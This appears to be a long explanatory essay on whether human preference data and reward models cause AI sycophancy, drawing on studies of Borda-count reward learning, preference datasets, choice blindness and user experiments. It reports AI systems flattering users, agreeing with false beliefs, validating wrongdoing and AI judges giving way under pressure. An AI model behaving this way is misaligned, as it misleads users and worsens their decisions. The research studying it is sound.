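A reward model is normally trained on choices from many people, which adds the problem in the table's fourth row. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they followed and any lapse in their judgement. In the two-value model, w, p and e are all hidden context, because the reward model receives only the prompt and the answers.

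Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers in the pool. This is because, when every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, the best fit makes each answer's predicted average win rate match its actual one, and answers with higher rewards have higher predicted win rates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces this link to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who assumed that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues extend it to choices affected by hidden context.

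Borda count can favour a flattering answer even when most people prefer a critical one. Suppose annotators compare three answers to the founder: a critical one, a flattering one and a vague one. Sixty per cent rank the critical answer first, the flattering one second and the vague one last. The other 40% rank the flattering answer first, the vague one second and the critical one last. The critical answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. The flattering answer beats the critical one only 40% of the time, but it always beats the vague one, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore scores the flattering answer highest. Without the vague answer, the critical one would come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failings of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to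 head.

Borda count also gives too little weight to how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but a few badly need to know about it. The reward model learns to give low scores to answers that mention it, even if the benefit to the few far outweighs the inconvenience to the rest. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. A similar error could occur if most users mildly enjoyed flattery and a few lost their savings because of it.

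Averaging does cancel some errors. If hidden context only adds random noise, of the same kind for every answer, the reward model still ranks answers by their average value. But an attraction to flattery always favours the flattering answers, so averaging does not remove it. *BA-DPO* (2026) shows that a bias shared by all annotators can pass completely into the learned reward, because it depends only on the prompt and the answer, while differences between annotators cannot. If all annotators have the same weakness for flattery, the reward model can therefore reproduce it exactly.

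Training without a separate reward model has the same problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO also follows Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range widens where hidden context makes people's choices inconsistent. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness judgements alone and 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness judgements alone, but only 53% when it was trained on both. The method therefore detected hidden context without data on which standard each annotator had used. It would be less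 useful if all the annotators shared a weakness for flattery, because there would be no disagreement to detect. Where annotators did disagree, a wide range would not show which of them were acting against their own considered views.

### Would simplicity or common sense settle it?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. By that rule, they would explain the 56.2% as mild approval of flattery, which takes only one number, rather than as a conflict between attraction and endorsement, which takes three. A standard reward model treats the figure in much the same way by default, because it gives each answer a single score and can't separately represent an attraction that the person disowns.

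Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity fails more generally to pick out the right explanation of behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be, including one in which the person wants nothing and just acts. Reversing both the person's wants and the planner that turns them into actions also adds almost nothing to the length, so "she wants criticism and pursues it with these biases" is about as simple as "she wants the opposite of criticism and pursues it in reverse".

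They also argue, less convincingly, that a sensible account of a person's wants and biases is probably much more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that human biases are intricate, that cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive people's wants from their behaviour. But a sensible account could be very complex and still be the shortest one that produces such complex behaviour. The laws of physics are also hard to find, and a list of every past event would fit the evidence too, but few physicists give up on simplicity for that reason.

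Even if the sensible account is the shortest, the reversed account is nearly as short. This would hardly matter in physics, since, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes, two theories with identical predictions are equally useful for making predictions. But an assistant must also decide whether to praise the founder's plan, and two explanations that predict the same click from her can call for opposite answers.

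An analyst can learn more from people's choices by making stronger assumptions than simplicity. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, Masatlioglu and Vu (2025) assume that a person sometimes deliberates and sometimes acts on impulse. When deliberating, the person always picks the best option. When acting on impulse, they pick with probabilities that depend on how attractive each option is. If this is right, an analyst can work out how often the person deliberates, how they rank the options and how attractive each option is, using only choices from sets of two and three options.

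For example, suppose the founder chooses among a critical, a flattering and a neutral answer, and deliberation always favours the critical one. Whenever she picks one of the other two, she must be acting on impulse. If she picks flattery three times as often as the neutral answer, impulse alone would favour flattery 75% of the time when only those two are on offer. If she actually picks flattery in only 45% of these two-way choices, deliberation must be overriding her impulse in 40% of them.

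The calculation works only if she deliberates equally often whatever the options are. An absurdly fawning third answer might make her wary, so that she deliberates more often. The model also does not establish that deliberation reveals what she really wants. Masatlioglu and Vu note that the same equations describe someone who sometimes follows a recommended ranking, which may not reflect that person's own values.

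People judge one another's wants and weaknesses without equations, so a developer might only need to give an algorithm some common sense. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers giving it a few labelled examples of what counts as a bias. In the optimistic case, these examples would help the algorithm use everything people have written about human motives, from psychology papers to novels. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate, and the algorithm goes wrong as soon as it meets a new kind of case. Armstrong's example is anchoring, a bias that looks much like a taste when described formally, in which an irrelevant number changes how much someone will pay for something.

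Since 2020 the optimistic case has become more plausible, because language models have learned from much of that writing and developers already use them as judges. The models could probably spot empty praise, but it is less clear whether they could tell when a nervous founder needs encouragement, since people disagree about that too.

A common-sense assumption can also do harm when it is false. Xu and colleagues tested the assumption that an answer's quality is unrelated to how elaborate it is. In a test where they had made this true, one judge, the language model Llama-3.1-8B, identified 50% of the five best answers without a correction for elaborateness and 82% with it. On real summaries, where longer ones tended to be better, the correction lowered the judges' success from 52% to 43%. Assuming that warmth never improves an answer could similarly teach an assistant to withhold praise that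 people had earned.

### Data that would separate the explanations

No assumption-free method exists, but different kinds of data can replace doubtful assumptions with more modest ones.

| Extra data | What it helps separate | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices by the same person | People who waver from people who always choose the same way | Earlier choices do not change later ones |
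| Rankings of three or more answers | Groups of annotators with different tastes | The groups have a known form |
| The same content with and without praise | The effect of praise from the effect of content | Adding praise changes nothing else |
| Choices before and after learning a relevant fact | A mistake from a real liking | The person believes and uses the fact |
| Choices made with more and less weight on attraction | Attraction from endorsement | Only the weight changes |
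| The person's opinion of flattery in general | Attraction from endorsement | The opinion is sincere and applies to this case |
| Expert labels | Deserved praise from sycophancy | The experts apply the right standard |

The second row reflects the finding in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) that comparisons of two answers cannot identify different types of annotators, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Absolute judgements can also help. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone do not determine both the average value of an answer and how widely opinions of it vary. Under its model, asking whether the answer meets each of two fixed standards determines both.

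Comparing two versions of the same content is especially informative. When Xu and colleagues had judges compare terse and elaborate versions of identical content, they could measure how much the judges favoured elaboration, which no number of ordinary comparisons had made possible. A developer could similarly show the founder the same criticism with and without compliments, and measure from her choices how much the compliments added. That measurement would still combine attraction and endorsement, because she might pick the complimentary version out of a belief that criticism should be kind.

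A developer could try to separate attraction from endorsement by changing the weight on attraction. In the two-value model, halving w would lower the founder's choice of flattery from 56.2% to 40.7% in both the first and second rows of the earlier table, so the test could not distinguish a fairly strong attraction with a high weight from a very strong one with a low weight. But the developer could calculate the endorsed value from the two choice rates, and it is −1 in both rows. Someone who mildly approved of flattery and felt no attraction would still choose it 56.2% of the time after w was halved.

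It is hard to know what changes the weight, and by how much. Giving people more time may not help, since a three-day delay made people more favourable to a flattering store in Chan and Sengupta's experiments. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Both should reflect the same underlying preferences but different biases, so their differences would help to expose the biases. This would need fewer assumptions than using either source alone, though someone would still have to decide which differences count as biases.

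An observer can sometimes tell users apart by giving them new evidence when watching their choices isn't enough. Biechy and colleagues had a simulated observer make an option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave up on it, while users with confirmation bias kept choosing it, and the observer could tell the two groups apart with high accuracy after 16 to 27 rounds. The method fails for some fixed biases. A user who overlooks some successes but perceives every failure correctly will see a series of forced failures just as an unbiased user does.

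The researchers warn that so many failures would drive real users away, and that nobody should invent outcomes to test people. A developer could more safely show the founder real customer-retention figures and ask her to choose again, although she might keep picking the praise because she did not believe the figures.

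## What existing preference datasets record

Several organisations have published large collections of human comparisons, and researchers who searched them for signs that people reward agreement found that they do, though usually by a small margin. Comparisons alone can show how often people pick flattering answers and whether they still do so when the user is wrong, but they can't show why people pick those answers.

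### The first evidence

Researchers who blame human feedback for sycophancy often cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The team studied HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers compared pairs of answers from an AI assistant. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of the dataset and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was friendlier, more truthful or more assertive, and which agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that the crowdworker chose an answer, with the other features equal. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with an answer's reward now a weighted sum of its features.

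The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in separate comparisons, about as many as a far more complex reward model Anthropic had trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, although assertiveness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made people more likely to pick an answer. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points. The founder in the invented example, who picked flattery 56.2% of the time, was about as far from an even split.

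The agreement feature also covers responses that aren't sycophantic, such as suggesting vegetarian recipes to a vegetarian or confirming a user's correct belief. The regression controls for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 judged it. Where GPT-4 misjudged which answer was true, a preference for the truth could look like a preference for agreement.

A second experiment used only false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that sound can travel through a vacuum, and prepared three replies to a user who stated each one. One reply corrected the user without giving details, another corrected the user and explained the error, and the third agreed with the user as persuasively as possible. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction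 highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. The bare correction's lack of detail probably explains much of the 95% figure.

Crowdworkers without internet access also compared the agreeing reply with the explained correction. They mostly preferred the correction, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the agreeing reply did not flatter them. Their errors are easier to explain as failures to recognize the truth than as a weakness for praise, and better information would probably have corrected many of them. The experiment therefore shows that people can reward a false answer while trying to reward a true one, but not that they enjoy flattery they condemn.

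The reward model also picked less sycophantic answers from the same candidates when the researchers put a request for honesty at the start of the conversation. It had evidently learned to score honest answers higher when a user asked for honesty than it did by default. The founder's request for blunt criticism might have a similar effect on a reward model, at least until the model had been trained on choices from enough people who asked for such criticism and then picked the praise.

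### Agreement when the user is right or wrong

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used a language model to identify the claims in a user's messages and rate how well the evidence supported each one. The model then rated each answer's agreeableness on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating what the user had said. In a test on 299 examples, this automatic grader matched the majority verdict of three researchers on inappropriate agreement 92% of the time.

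They applied the grader to three datasets:

- In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves.
- In Chatbot Arena, an open website, real users vote between two answers, usually from different models.
- In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four answers, for a project on how people's values differ.

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept the ones in which the user had made at least one claim, about 41,800. For Community Alignment, they compared the chosen answer with each rejected answer. The margin in the table, in percentage points, is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

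| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, so the margins understate people's preference for the more agreeable answer. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people preferred it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment.

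Much of that lean may be harmless, because users are often right. The next table gives the margins for several kinds of claim. "Contested" claims are ones that informed people disagree about, and "unverifiable" claims concern the user's own experience or situation, which nobody else can check.

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
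| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment well but Chatbot Arena less well, because the margin there is largest for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, which an assistant should disagree with.

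A direct count of errors shows a weaker preference for agreement. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer alone agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of comparisons, and the rejected answer alone did so in 8.8%. The difference was also about 2 percentage points in HH-RLHF, and it was close to zero in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters were more decisive about the opposite error, in which an assistant challenges a user who is right. The preferred answer alone made that error in 2.2% of comparisons, and the rejected answer alone did in 6.3%. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

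The founder asked for criticism, and the grader also recorded how open each user seemed to it. When users in Chatbot Arena made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, the preferred answer was slightly less agreeable than the rejected one, with a margin of −3.5. When equally open users made a claim that merely lacked support, the preferred answer was more agreeable, with a margin of +13.8. The margin for such claims was +9.3 in HH-RLHF and −2.0 in Community Alignment. The founder's two-year retention figure is unsupported rather than plainly false. If the Chatbot Arena pattern holds, users who invite criticism tend to prefer correction when they are wrong, but not when their claim is hopeful and unsupported.

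The researchers published margins for any of these smaller slices with more than 100 comparisons, but gave no confidence intervals. In a slice of that size, chance alone could move the margin by 10 points or more, so a margin of −2.3 is poor evidence that Community Alignment's annotators dislike unwarranted agreement. The grading adds uncertainty too. When two other language models did the grading, the overall margin was still positive in every dataset, but any two of the three graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, in only 54% to 61% of cases.

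A different measure of sycophancy also produced small differences. ELEPHANT is a benchmark for social sycophancy, or excessive protection of a user's self-image. Its creators, several of whom also worked on Cheng and colleagues' experiments with interpersonal conflicts, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice in three datasets. The preferred answers offered emotional validation more often (38% against 33%) and avoided direct guidance more often (58% against 54%). They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem (18% against 19%). In HH-RLHF, the validation gap was one point (5% against 4%). Bhattacharjee and colleagues also describe the differences as small.

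The flattering answer did harm by leaving the founder's assumption about customers unchallenged. People showed no preference for this type of sycophancy on the ELEPHANT measure, but they did prefer answers that were a little warmer and less direct. A developer might be able to keep the warmth and still train the assistant to question premises, provided the warm answers in the training data do not usually leave premises unchallenged.

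### Who was choosing, and in what role

Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment may differ because they asked people to do different things. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a Chatbot Arena voter may pick whichever answer they personally like, whereas a Community Alignment annotator may be thinking more explicitly about values. If so, Chatbot Arena records the momentary preference of the person being agreed with, and Community Alignment records something closer to a considered judgement. The founder might then choose the praise as a user and mark it down as an annotator.

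HH-RLHF only partly fits this explanation. Its crowdworkers were imagining that they had written the request, yet its overall margin was the largest of the three. On invalid moral claims, its margin was much closer to Community Alignment's than to Chatbot Arena's.

The datasets also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of role. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples involved factual claims, against 59% in Community Alignment. Claims about the user's own character or abilities appeared in 37% of Community Alignment examples and 10% of those from Chatbot Arena, which also had the largest share of users who seemed closed to disagreement. The annotators came from different places and judged answers from different models. Language probably explains little, since the margin in the English part of Community Alignment was 0.7. When more was at stake for the user, the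 margin roughly doubled in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3, but fell in HH-RLHF, from 12.5 to 2.9, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

A proper test would show the same pairs of answers to people from one pool and randomly assign each person a role. Some would write the prompt and judge the replies to it, some would pretend to have written it, and others would judge on behalf of a stranger. The instruction could also vary, from "pick the one you like" to "pick the one that serves this person best". Studies of live users and of interfaces designed to change labels are closer to this test than three existing datasets can be.

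Even that test would need a question about what annotators think of flattery. Otherwise a margin like +23.4 could come from people who disapproved of flattery but picked it anyway, or from people who thought the user was right.

### Agreement that does not come from human choices

Developers can also accidentally reward agreement when they replace human annotators with AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 appealing values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. The language model Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. Its rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

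The researchers trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that emphasized each value and with rubrics that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average and the second group 36.9%. With 20 values picked at random, the effects went in both directions, so the experiment shows that a rubric can have this side effect but not that most do. This makes it difficult to train on stated attitudes, because people who object to flattery generally approve of empathy and support, and a judge that applies that approval too literally can reward flattery.

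A preference for agreement in a dataset also doesn't establish where an assistant's sycophancy came from. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks at successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, each model's score on every benchmark was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These models had therefore acquired most of their sycophancy before they learned from preferences.

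### Ratings without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels express a weak preference or none, whereas this discussion has so far treated every label as expressing one. They borrow two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. A *non-attitude* is an answer that someone with no opinion gives to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For instance, people may choose one option but rate the other higher, because choosing and rating draw attention to different things.

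To look for both in AI training data, the researchers used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed this and 24 other cases as non-attitudes, because the exchange gave the person little to have a preference about. They classed 14 more as constructed preferences. In one of these, an annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

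The researchers picked these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so they are not a sample of ordinary labels. A changeable score for a greeting also counted as a non-attitude almost by definition. A broader count, which included nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person, covered 683 pairs. In about 20% of them, the two scores differed by 15 points or more.

The researchers also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100, but rated a differently worded request for much the same thing 0. Across pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

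Such inconsistency did not average out in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The new verdicts were not necessarily better. Someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent, so the consistent annotators may have been stricter without being more perceptive. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They answer the objection that the inconsistent annotators were not paying attention by noting that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

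Non-attitudes and constructed preferences have different consequences for flattery. Someone with a non-attitude neither enjoys nor condemns flattery, and may click more or less at random. Suppose a fifth of annotators did so, while the rest picked flattery 56.2% of the time. The overall rate would be 55.0%, and the lead the reward model gives flattery would fall from 0.25 to 0.20. Purely random clicks could not have produced that lead, because they only shrink it.

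Constructed preferences are closer to the founder's situation. She has a reason to reject the flattering answer and a reason to like it, and her choice may depend on which is on her mind when she clicks. In the two-value model, the weight on attraction would then change from one occasion to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses one answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on, if the variation comes from legitimate considerations. They would not train on variation that comes from surface wording or the order of the answers. Enjoyment of praise is hard to classify because someone who thinks an assistant should make people feel good would count it as legitimate, while someone who condemns flattery would not.

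### Choices that people do not recognize

*Choice blindness* experiments test how well people know their own preferences. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly handed them the photo of the face they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

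Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the method to AI feedback. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After four of those choices, Wu showed them only the answer they had rejected, under a heading that called it the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the selection. People failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps (confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 reported none.

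In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose an answer that traced the name to the planet Venus, then saw in its place a confused answer that described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this second answer as "specific and accurate".

The written justifications make the result less extreme than 91% suggests:

| What the justification contained | Share of swaps |
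|---|---|
| An explicit objection that this was not the chosen answer | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer the person had actually chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the substituted answer | 21.0% |
| General praise that could fit either answer | 35.5% |

In about a third of the swaps, people apparently remembered something about their real choice and wrote about that. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed and kept quiet. The 21% are the clearest cases of people inventing reasons for a choice they had not made.

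The swap also came after the choice, so a dataset would still contain the answer the person originally picked. Because the experiment did not ask anyone to choose again, it cannot show how often people would have repeated their choice. Wu reports that participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many of the comparisons were close, but two people can disagree about a pair of answers while each has a stable view.

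Wu reversed some labels at random before training reward models, to find out what unstable labels would do. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers for a small model, and reversing 33% halved it for a larger one. Developers might not notice, because the usual test of a reward model counts only how often it scores the preferred answer higher. With 10% of labels reversed, the small model's accuracy on that test fell by 0.9 percentage points. Reversing labels on close comparisons did much more damage. Two answers that differ only in flattery might be a close comparison for someone who both likes and dislikes flattery.

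AI judges had a related weakness. When Wu correctly named the answer that each of 15 language models had picked but said the other was much better, the typical model gave way about 91% of the time. The models did better when Wu calmly told them they had picked the other answer. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but the models could still see their earlier reasoning, and some did much worse without it. Such a judge might decline to reward flattery in a neutral comparison but still defer to a user who insisted that the praise was right.

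The justifications matter more than the missed swaps for the split between disapproval and attraction, because a developer who asks annotators to explain each choice may still be unable to tell the two apart. The founder could pick the flattering answer because she enjoyed it and then sincerely write that it was more thorough. An explanation might still help when it points to something specific in the chosen answer, but a general one is weak evidence of why she chose it.

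People can also miss changes to their stated attitudes. Wu cites earlier experiments in which researchers secretly reversed people's answers to moral and political questions. Participants noticed between 33% and 50% of the reversals, and some defended the opposite of what they had said. In another experiment, reversed political answers changed how people intended to vote. So a person's stated disapproval of flattery may also depend partly on how someone asks about it. But it is probably more stable than a choice between two unfamiliar answers, because people noticed reversals of their moral views several times as often as Wu's participants noticed a swapped answer.

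## What users approve of in their own conversations

A user who asks about her own quarrel or business plan has more to gain from hearing that she is right than an annotator does when judging answers to other people's questions. In experiments published in 2026, people usually preferred a chatbot that supported them to one that criticized them or stayed neutral, but they did not prefer one that was more sycophantic than an ordinary assistant. In real conversations with Claude, users gave high ratings to those in which it risked misleading them, but low ratings to those in which they had acted on its advice and regretted it.

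### Support, criticism and neutrality

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the Reddit users. The third experiment was the live chat about participants' own conflicts.

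Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher on every measure. The table shows the differences in points, on scales that run up to 7. None of the 95% confidence intervals includes zero.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, varying the reply's style (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying the supposed source (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
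| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants in the imagined disputes gave higher ratings to advice that was worse by the Reddit users' standard. The live chat has no such standard, because nobody else knew who had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues had also instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong and had good reason to think its answers were poor. Given this, a quality gap of less than half a point is fairly small.

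The participants may not have realized that they were rewarding flattery. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, they called the sycophantic and critical chatbots objective equally often. The models seldom told users directly that they were right, and tended to support them in neutral, academic language. In one test, a user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship apart from money.

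Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the study, told Stanford that users know models flatter them but not that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. But someone who knows that chatbots flatter people can still miss it in a particular reply. If participants thought the replies were fair, their ratings recorded approval of what seemed to be fairness.

This mistake would matter because people who thought the adviser was more objective were also more affected by its sycophancy. Of the participants who read a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault in their letters to the other person in the imagined dispute, compared with 50% of those who read a sycophantic one.

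The comparison was with a critic, so the ratings could reflect dislike of criticism more than liking for support. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues added a neutral chatbot to separate the two. For its replies, GPT-4o wrote an ordinary answer and a second step removed any validating language. Each of 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C. One was sycophantic, one was neutral, and one challenged the user's reasoning.

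When asked which chatbot they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% of participants picked the sycophantic one. The published test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% picked the other two. Neither the order in which people tried the chatbots nor the topic made a detectable difference.

People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned useful advice. Some people in each group may still have chosen for the advice, so Ibrahim and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that people chose the sycophantic chatbot for the feeling of being understood and not for the quality of its advice. In the team's three-week trial, participants also rated their conversations with the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than other participants rated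 theirs with the neutral one.

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked 228 other people how much they wanted various kinds of support, either from an AI system or from someone close to them. People wanted emotional support less from an AI than from a person (by 0.77 standard deviations), and also wanted recognition of their strengths less from an AI (by 0.64). They wanted information and practical advice about equally from either. Yet when 391 people tried a chatbot, the sycophantic version scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and recognition (by 0.73), and barely differed on information (by 0.07).

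Sycophantic responses therefore gave people what they had said they mainly look for in friends and family. What people say they want from AI differs from what they reward, but this does not amount to disapproval, because someone can care less about sympathy from a chatbot than from a friend and still welcome it.

People can also rate each conversation highly and still end up worse off in other parts of their lives. By the end of the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with others. Someone rating a single chat would have had no reason to lower the rating because of this difference.

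Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that people also gave lower ratings to a chatbot designed to be accurate and polite. In the study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one of four randomly assigned versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits and disagree where appropriate, while remaining respectful. The default version had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic.

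On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points less respectful than the default, 0.64 less satisfying and 0.52 less trustworthy. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued against the model's answers to factual questions. By the end, the objective version was right most often of the four, at 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

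The participants did not see that test, and the policy questions have no agreed answers, so nobody knowingly preferred falsehood to truth. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so Naveed and Fain cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the tone. If people mainly disliked the tone, a developer might recover the lost ratings by making the chatbot warmer without making it agree more.

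Naveed and Fain also had 198 people use the four versions to get feedback on two short emails. People who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, while those who used the mildly sycophantic version added about 7. But a language model's scores for the finished emails showed no significant difference in quality, so someone who preferred the mildly sycophantic version for this task would have lost little by using it.

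### No reward for extra sycophancy

In the same experiment, neither sycophantic version did better than the default. Subtracting the published differences puts the strongly sycophantic version 0.03 points above the default on respect and 0.12 below it on satisfaction. Roughly 50 people used each version, so a small preference could have gone undetected, but approval did not show the steady rise one might expect if people simply wanted more agreement.

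On three sets of questions, the default version already gave the answer the user favoured in 72% to 80% of cases. A model that ignored the user's opinion would do so about half the time.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested how making a chatbot more sycophantic affects people's decisions. Each of 1,500 people made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to another person, or how far to revise an estimate after new evidence. They first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to chat with an ordinary chatbot, chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or have no chat before deciding.

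The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought opposing choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together compared with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% predicted that the advice would drive people's choices further apart.

The extra instructions made the chatbot much more one-sided. The ordinary version was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely.

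People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, when their choice could affect which help they got with a later decision. This last result is the weakest, because it is not significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers suggest that existing assistants may already be near users' "bliss point", the amount of validation people like best, which would explain why people can like sycophancy without wanting more of it.

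### Different baselines and different tasks

These experiments appear to disagree about whether people like sycophancy, but they compared different things.

| Experiment | Topic | Less sycophantic chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot | Which people favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | A conflict of their own | Treats the user as in the wrong | Endorses users about as often as commercial assistants | The more sycophantic one |
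| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice of three | A personal situation | Neutral or challenging | Supports the user's views | The more sycophantic one |
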